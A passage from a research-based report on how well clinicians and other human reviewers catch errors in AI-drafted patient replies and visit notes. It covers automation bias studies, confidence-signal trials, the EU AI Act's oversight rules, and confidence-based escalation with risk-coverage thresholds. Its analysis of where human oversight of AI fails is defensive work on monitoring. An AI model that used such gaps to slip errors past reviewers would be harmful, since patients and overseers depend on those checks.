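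This was a small simulation. Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, which is compatible with a true catch rate of about 9% to 49%, and the study's four errors cannot represent every mistake a model might make. Because the patients were fictional, the physicians had no history with them and could not harm them. The physicians may have been less careful than they would be at work, but they would also be busier there. Every message came with a draft, so the study did not measure how many of these physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply.

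### Editing a draft or writing from scratch

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that doctors wrote with and without a model's draft. Nine eye surgeons at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a draft from GPT-4o, or telling the model how to change its draft. Two of the other surgeons then rated each answer without knowing which method had produced it.

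| Method | Average time per answer | Drafts changed | Answers rated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52 seconds | – | 14 of 144 |
| Editing the draft | 28 seconds | 34 of 144 | 7 of 144 |
| Instructing the model | 46 seconds | 51 of 144 | 5 of 144 |

Answers that began as drafts were safer on average than those the surgeons wrote alone. They were also more complete, partly because they were nearly four times as long. But the raters saw only the final answers, so the study does not show whether the surgeons' editing made the drafts safer or the drafts were already that safe.

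The surgeons corrected some obvious errors. One draft told patients that cataract surgery does not involve putting a needle in the eye, and a surgeon changed it to say that it does. Another surgeon left in advice that patients could wash their heads after one week, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". A reviewer who applies that standard will correct obvious errors but approve doubtful advice.

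All the time saved by direct editing came from drafts the surgeons accepted unchanged. Editing a draft took them 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch. Judging from the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, which is long enough to read a short paragraph but leaves little time to look anything up.

### How often a draft is dangerous

The harm from a low catch rate depends on how many drafts are dangerous. In a 2024 study at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages. They judged 58% of the replies acceptable without editing and 7% unsafe if sent unedited.

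If reviewers corrected only a third of those unsafe drafts, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, about 4.7% of the replies that patients received would still be unsafe. This is only an illustration, because the share of unsafe drafts and the correction rate both come from simulations with older models.

Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues had six clinicians rate replies to 51 selected messages without knowing the source of each reply. On a five-point scale, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95, compared with 4.27 for a system using GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians also thought the newer drafts would need less editing, but the study did not measure editing time. Cao and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical safety.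 If reviewers become less vigilant as drafts improve, as Biro and colleagues suggest, they may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Clinicians discard most drafts

In practice, hospital reviewers use only a minority of the drafts they are offered. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, Mandal and colleagues (2025) studied 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, using audit logs that record each action a person takes in the system. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the model's instructions raised the rate from 12% to 20%.

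Staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they started with a draft and 355 seconds when they did not, a saving of 24 seconds, or about 7%, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But they passed over about four drafts for every one they used, so the saving would disappear if glancing at each unused draft took more than six seconds. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

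Staff chose when to use a draft, so the tool may not have caused the 24-second difference. If they tended to use drafts for simple messages, those replies would have been quicker anyway.

Drafts also saved little or no time in earlier pilots. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (2024) reported that clinicians at Stanford used 20% of drafts. They felt less burdened and exhausted, but their reading and writing times did not change. In the study with the elbow example, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and sent longer replies, but the time they took to reply did not change.

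A low rate of use could mean that clinicians are rejecting bad drafts or just that they prefer their own wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from 1,570 real drafts at Stanford. An LLM judge, given clinicians' replies to similar messages, found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among the 1,438 they discarded.

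Discarding therefore removed 96% of the errors that the judge found, but also about nine in ten of the drafts in which the judge found nothing wrong. The patients still got replies, which the clinicians had to write themselves.

Obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer or the wrong patient's name, were less common in the drafts that clinicians used. Some omissions, such as not directing the patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinicians miss these subtler errors, but the largest such difference they report is 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages among 132 drafts. The judge's detailed labels are also a weak measure, since they matched a physician's on only half of 100 sampled messages. Clinicians may have corrected the drafts they used before sending them.

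### How much editing a draft needs

A draft can contain no errors and still need so much editing that it saves no time. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated this editing work at Dartmouth College. The university's announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which were real patients' messages paired with clinicians' own replies, not AI drafts. The researchers used about 144,000 of them to train models and tested drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. The hospital network was not using these models to answer patients.

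The researchers used software to compare each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message. A small language model checked each sentence of the clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. The software counted content missing from the draft as something the clinician would have to add, and draft content with no match in the clinician's reply as something to delete. It combined the additions and deletions into a score between 0 and 1, much as CitizenQuery-UK combines precision and recall.

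The best commercial model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro when given instructions describing what clinicians' replies usually contain. Its drafts covered 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Its combined score was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing work.

That score is not an error rate, because a draft can differ from one clinician's reply without being wrong. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored only 0.24, so clinicians evidently answer the same message in different ways.

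Some differences between the drafts and clinicians' replies were clinically important. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies but only 2% of drafts from three small models without special instructions or training. Medical assessments appeared in 34% of clinicians' replies and 89% of those drafts. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A groundedness check would probably not flag the draft, because its fault was a missing question. Training on clinicians' priorities raised the small models' rate of symptom questions to 29%.

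Nobody timed any editing in this study, so the 26% reduction is a prediction. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says in the announcement that colleagues save about a quarter of their time when drafts help with short messages. But he adds that fixing a draft may take longer than writing a new reply if 75% of the text needs changes. The predicted reduction would leave about that much work. Burdick guesses that clinicians would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for the benefit to be substantial.

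### Dictated notes and the people who corrected them

Human review worked much better on dictated notes. It reduced the share of notes produced by speech recognition that had at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *For the record*.

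Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated at two American health organisations. The software only had to turn speech into text, so its errors were mostly misheard, missing or added words. A professional transcriptionist corrected each note, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcripts of the recordings.

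| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's corrections | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's signature | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists cut significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then cut the rest by about half. Most of the improvement therefore came from people whose job was to correct transcripts. The physicians may have faced harder errors, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easy ones.

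But some physicians seem to have signed notes without reading them closely. Transcriptionists mark inaudible words with question marks for the physician to fill in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant.

Missing words were slightly more likely than other errors to remain in the signed notes. The signed notes contained 4.7% as many missing-word errors as the software transcripts, and 3.7% as many errors of other kinds. In one case, the physician dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", which left what looked like a normal prescription, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put the words back.

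### AI-drafted visit notes

An AI scribe has a harder task than dictation software because it records the conversation between doctor and patient and selects what to include in the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians created 7,545 notes with the tool and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if left uncorrected, with 4 and 5 indicating a risk of serious harm.

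| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something from the conversation that the tool wrongly put in the note or attributed to the wrong person, such as recording a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. The serious errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned, and the omission of a CT scan the physician had discussed. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5.

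Omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. The physicians judged draft notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and could report only the errors they noticed. An omission would not appear in the table if the physician had also forgotten the missing detail. The pilot also evaluated the drafts rather than the signed notes, so it does not show how many of these errors the physicians removed.

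The editing records also don't show whether physicians checked the drafts carefully. Among 960 notes with data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of notes untouched. They may have checked the untouched notes carefully, since they found no problems in 68% of the drafts they assessed. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 2% to 69% of words changed, which probably reflects personal habits and specialties as well as the quality of the drafts.

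When clinicians do edit these notes, they mostly change medical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, analysed 713 edits in 200 notes from another Californian hospital system. Of these edits, 40% involved tests and other orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medication, while only 7% concerned tone or degree of certainty. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg". This is good evidence that review corrects some errors. But the researchers selected notes that clinicians had edited and compared the drafts only with the final versions, so they could not count the errors that clinicians missed.

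### Why review worked better for dictation

Two of these studies allow at least a rough estimate of how many errors the reviewers removed:

| Reviewers | What they could check against | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcriptionists (Zhou and colleagues) | A recording of the dictation | 91% |
| Physicians signing dictated notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Mainly their own memory | 49% of those left |
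| Physicians reviewing drafted replies (Biro and colleagues) | The patient's message and their own knowledge | About 33% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the reviewers' roles probably matter. Transcriptionists are paid to find discrepancies, while physicians review drafts between other tasks and hope to save time. Zhou and colleagues warn that moving all the editing from transcriptionists to clinicians could increase errors if clinicians lack time to review their notes properly. Hospitals that use AI drafts without a dedicated checker rely on physicians, who removed a smaller share of errors than transcriptionists did in these studies.

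The recording is probably just as important, because a transcriptionist who doubts a word can replay it to settle the question. A physician checking a drafted reply has no equivalent source. The patient's message may describe the symptoms of ketoacidosis without naming it, so the physician has to work out the diagnosis independently of the draft. The next section covers biases that make this harder and attempts to counter them.

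Missing facts are usually harder to find than wrong words, but that cannot fully explain the poor result for drafted replies, because at least 13 of the 20 physicians also left the misspelled drug name uncorrected. Reviewers can miss even a visible error like this if they read mainly for the general sense.

AI tools that draft visit notes record the conversation, so physicians could check the notes against a recording, as they can with dictation. O'Kane and colleagues write that products differ in whether they keep recordings and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but if it happens before the physician signs the note, the physician can check it only against memory.

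An error in a signed note can also spread. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that hospitals should measure what happens after signing, because other staff copy and summarise notes and later AI tools read them. Those tools may include the model that drafts replies to the patient. If an AI scribe wrongly records that a patient has diabetes and the physician misses the error, a later draft could repeat it. A clinician who checked that draft against the record would not catch the mistake, because the record contains it too.

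## Why reviewers miss errors, and what has helped

Automation bias makes reviewers miss errors in two ways. A reviewer may accept a wrong suggestion despite having evidence against it, like the physicians who left outdated vaccine advice in a drafted reply. A reviewer may also overlook something because the machine's output left it out, as when another draft omitted the signs of a blood clot. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission errors and omission errors. An omission error here is the reviewer's lapse, though a fact missing from the draft often causes it.

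### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later in medicine, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. A well-known medical study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), predates the wide use of language models in hospitals. In it, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

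Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% and 45.5% of the time, so even they gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

These figures do not measure real screening. The system was simulated, it erred far more often than products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison with radiologists working without AI, so the radiologists might have misjudged some of those mammograms anyway.

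People also defer to bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. A hospital that adds a second clinician to check the first may therefore gain little if the second can see the first one's verdict.

### Overlooking what the machine did not mention

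An eye-tracking study from 2026 measured the second form of the bias by having ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examine 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Hall reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that the AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the mammograms. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity to these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader therefore found about 10 of the 14 cancers without AI, but only five or six when using software that had not marked them.

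The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that reviewers can take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Similarly, a clinician who reads a drafted reply about a stomach bug may be less likely to think of diabetic ketoacidosis than one who reads only the patient's message.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Training reviewers is one possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations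 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it for its list of possible diagnoses, its use of evidence for and against them, and its recommended next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After adjustment, the group with planted errors scored 14.0 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

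The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical digest.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make human approval a dependable check. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare against.

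### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The trial also does not show that the physicians given flawed advice would have done better without ChatGPT, since nobody worked without it. Error-free advice may well have raised the other group's scores. If unaided physicians would have scored 65% on these cases, advice that was wrong half the time still helped them, but if they would have scored 80%, it harmed them.

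Unlike the Pakistani trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) included physicians without AI. They scored a median of 74% with conventional resources, compared with 76% for those who also had GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But the two studies used different doctors and cases, so the 74% doesn't show how physicians without AI would have scored in the Pakistani trial.

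Whether imperfect advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. Writing e for that share:

average effect = (1 − e) × gain when the advice is right − e × loss when it is wrong

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for this calculation. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, either alone at first or with an AI's verdict from the start. When a language model explained the verdict, correct verdicts raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong ones lowered it by 21.1 points. The AI was wrong in 2 of 12 cases, so the average effect was a gain of about 7.7 points. By the same formula, if people had trusted the AI just as much, its advice would have lowered average accuracy only if it had been wrong more than 39% of the time.

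Advice can help on average and still do serious harm when it is wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) looked at both effects. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations by voice, some with a diagnostic assistant and some with no outside help. They could list up to three diagnoses, and the list included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6).

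When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it in 55.8% of cases, while doctors who could not see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 38.8%. Some apparent copying is therefore a doctor and a model independently making the same mistake on a hard case. The 17-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

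### Fluency, time pressure and rare errors

Fluent writing can make a wrong answer sound more certain than it is. Sánchez considers it plausible that this worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested it directly. Xu and colleagues come closest with their mole experiment, in which a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 14.6 points when it came with only a confidence level and by 21.1 points when a language model explained it. The public trusted these explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

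How hard an answer is to check also affects whether reviewers catch its errors. A radiologist can quickly inspect the spot that software has marked on an image, but Sánchez argues that checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an AI more often when its output was harder to verify.

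Reviewers under time pressure have less chance to do this work. The registered plan for a second trial in Pakistan, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists heavy caseloads, fatigue and financial incentives to work quickly among the likely causes of automation bias. Neither trial tested these causes, and both allowed about twelve minutes per case, far longer than the eye surgeons seem to have spent on the drafts they left unchanged.

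Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of text may behave differently from people searching images, but they too have reason to relax, because most of what they check is sound. If 2% of drafts contain a serious error, a clinician will read about 49 sound drafts for each dangerous one.

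Errors were common in the experiments on automation bias. The advice was wrong in 22% of the drafts that Biro and colleagues used, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases in Pakistan. Participants who notice several errors in an hour may become suspicious of the rest, so real reviewers, who see errors less often, could miss an even larger share.

Long use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers rely on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Differences between the patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall, and no one has shown that it lasts.

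### A warning light for doubtful advice

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each AI output and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to RSNA, a radiologists' society. The second Pakistani trial tested a version of the first suggestion. Qazi, Ali and colleagues published the results in June 2026.

In one study, 72 physicians trained in AI were split into two groups and worked through six cases. Both groups saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

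The light was a form of LLM judge. Three models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Under the plan, the light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy was 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so only two were independent of the model that wrote the recommendations.

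This is the best evidence so far that a change in design can help physicians deal with wrong advice, but the benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the reminder. Its comparison groups, physicians and ChatGPT versions also differed from those in the first trial, so the results don't show that the light and reminder together recovered about half of the 14 points lost there.

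The biggest gap is how physicians respond when the light is wrong. A red light on a sound recommendation could lead a physician to abandon the right diagnosis. An orange or green light on a wrong one could reassure the physician, like the missing marks on the mammograms. An overall score cannot show how often either happened, so a hospital would need separate results for correct and incorrect recommendations under each colour.

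The light may also work less well on a model's own mistakes than on the errors the researchers planted. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a natural error is more likely than a planted one to get past all three raters.

General warnings have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that a warning reduced the bias people acquired from an AI. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians evidence that contradicted an AI's classifications, but the physicians did not use it to override the AI. In one experiment, they failed to notice that a treatment did not work at all.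 When a warning is attached to a particular answer, the reviewer at least knows where to look.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation should, in theory, give reviewers something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three formats. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of these forms of advice from GPT-4:

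| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

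The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was wrong as well as the diagnosis. The radiologists who received lists of diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first suggestion, even though such lists are standard practice in medicine and are meant to keep doctors from settling on one answer too early.

The gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made its diagnoses more accurate. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, though this excluded the cases where the format was most likely to matter. Radiologists also followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer, so the reasoning did not clearly help them spot errors.

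Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. The result is therefore weak evidence for the conclusion Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that clinicians recognise the AI's mistakes. Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

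When people see the advice may also matter. Some of Xu and colleagues' participants made their own diagnosis first, while others saw the AI's suggestion first. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. "Deferential" meant that a person was right only in cases where the AI was right, so the label would also fit a physician who could not have diagnosed the other cases alone. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Zewe reports a suggestion that users commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This seems sensible, but clinicians would then have to work out the answer before reading a drafted reply, which would remove much of the time the draft saves.

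Across a wider set of studies, explanations have raised clinicians' trust more clearly than they have improved safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six measured safety, and two of those reported an improvement while two reported harm. A hospital should not treat greater trust as a success unless clinicians also reject more of the wrong answers.

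### A trial with no detectable copying

Evidence from real clinics is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Two thirds of the patients described their symptoms to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before the visit. The chatbot then sent the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read each report for about 15 seconds, and consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot on their own than for those who did not use it.

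If specialists had copied the reports, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the rest, but software could tell the two sets apart little better than chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in any of five areas, including diagnosis, tests and treatment.

These specialists questioned and examined the patient before writing anything, unlike a clinician who approves a drafted reply. Having their own evidence may have protected them from automation bias.

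But the result does not show that specialists caught the chatbot's errors. The researchers did not plant any, and comparing whole sets of notes could miss a few cases in which a specialist adopted a wrong diagnosis. The reports and notes agreed on about two thirds of diagnoses and disagreed on at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. When specialists did fill it in, their notes agreed with the chatbot's reports more than 90% of the time. This could be because the chatbot was usually right or because specialists usually accepted what it reported.

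### Whether the law should rely on human oversight

Many governments respond to the risk of automated errors by requiring a person to oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot reliably make the corrections the policies expect of them. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can cite the human reviewer to justify adopting a flawed system it could not otherwise defend. The agency and its supplier can also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

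Some failures are also invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time. Sánchez describes a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could ignore any alert, but none of them could see the overall pattern.

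Defenders of human oversight can reply that organisations can design and test it like any other check. Transcriptionists who could check dictated notes against the recordings removed most of the serious errors. The traffic-light trial suggests the display can also help. A hospital could plant known errors in a few drafts to measure what share its reviewers catch, and intercept any of those drafts that they approve. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images.

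Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians override the AI and testing how they perform without it, but notes that both measures still need validation. We can't tell from an override rate alone whether anyone read the drafts carefully, and the same is true of the editing records for visit notes.

Green accepts part of this reply. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. The main disagreement is therefore about what an organisation may do while it lacks that evidence. Current results strongly support making it wait where an error could cause serious harm. A hospital whose reviewers miss two thirds of dangerous drafts needs a better system or a more effective check than requiring a clinician to click "approve".

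Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article explicitly mentions. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

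Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate, so a developer could provide an override button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether reviewers correct any errors. But the word "effectively" gives regulators a basis for demanding such evidence. The training in the Pakistani trial covered much of what reviewers should understand under Article 14, yet planted errors still lowered the physicians' scores.

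These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing people's eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that only explains published rules would probably not count as high-risk, and a tool that drafts replies to patients might count only if it qualifies as a medical device.

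## Choosing which answers a person must read

Reviewers who have to read every answer tend to miss errors, so some organisations use escalation, sending selected answers to a person and releasing the rest automatically. The benefit depends on whether the selected answers contain most of the errors and whether reviewers catch more errors when they have less to read.

### Four designs compared

An organisation can have staff review every answer, as hospitals generally do with drafted replies to patients. It can instead select answers at random, or by topic or severity, such as every answer that mentions a drug dose. It can also select answers with low confidence, using a score such as how much a model's repeated answers to the same question disagree.

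Suppose a system writes 10,000 answers and 500 are wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors they see if they read every answer, but 70% if they read only 1,000 and can spend longer on each. They correct every error they catch. The 1,000 answers with the lowest confidence contain 60% of the errors, and 1,000 chosen for their sensitive topics contain 20%.

| Design | Answers read | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors left |
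|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Lowest-confidence tenth | 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 290 |
| Sensitive topics | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 430 |
| Random tenth | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 465 |

Reading only the lowest-confidence tenth of answers leaves slightly fewer errors than reading them all. But if reviewers caught only 40% of the errors they read in both cases, reading the tenth would leave 380 errors. A higher catch rate is plausible for the tenth because 30% of those answers are wrong, compared with 5% overall, and people miss fewer errors when errors are common.

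The result also reverses if the model is often confident when it is wrong. If the lowest-confidence tenth of answers contains only 30% of the errors, reviewers see 150 errors and catch 105, so 395 remain. With these catch rates, selecting by confidence catches more errors than reading everything only if that tenth contains more than 57% of them. An outdated page about the heating grant could easily cause confident errors that no reviewer would see.

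The table understates the value of selecting answers by topic because it counts all errors equally. The 70 errors caught this way might include most of those that could injure someone. Topic rules can also catch errors in answers the model gave with high confidence, provided the software recognises the topic.

Random selection removes the fewest errors, but it can show how many go undetected among the confident answers. Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, combine the two approaches in a framework for business finance decisions. Experts review uncertain cases, and the samples people check also include a smaller share of confident ones.

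That smaller share still has to be large enough to estimate how many unread answers are wrong. In the example, 200 of the 9,000 unread answers are wrong (2.2%), or 350 (3.9%) if confident errors are common. A random sample of 200 would contain about four errors in the first case and eight in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the two cases apart reliably. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 22 errors in the first case and 39 in the second, a difference that is easier to detect.

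### Choosing a threshold from the risk–coverage curve

To decide how many answers to release unread, an organisation can have people label a sample of answers as right or wrong and then sort it by confidence. Coverage is the share of answers released automatically, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table extends the example with two more invented points:

| Coverage | Answers left for staff | Risk |
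|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 5.0% (500 of 10,000) |
| 90% | 1,000 | 2.2% (200 of 9,000) |
| 70% | 3,000 | 1.0% (70 of 7,000) |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.5% (25 of 5,000) |

Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the confidence score contained no information about errors, the curve would be flat at 5%.

One way to choose a threshold is to set a maximum risk and release as many answers as possible within it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this the central calibration problem. With a limit of 1% here, an organisation can release 70% of the answers, and its staff must read the other 3,000. If they can read only 1,000, the organisation must accept a risk of 2.2%.

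Another way is to compare costs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* traces this approach to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against the cost of rejecting a case. With an allowance for errors that the reviewer misses, the rule is to send an answer to a person when:

(1 − p) × s × L > c

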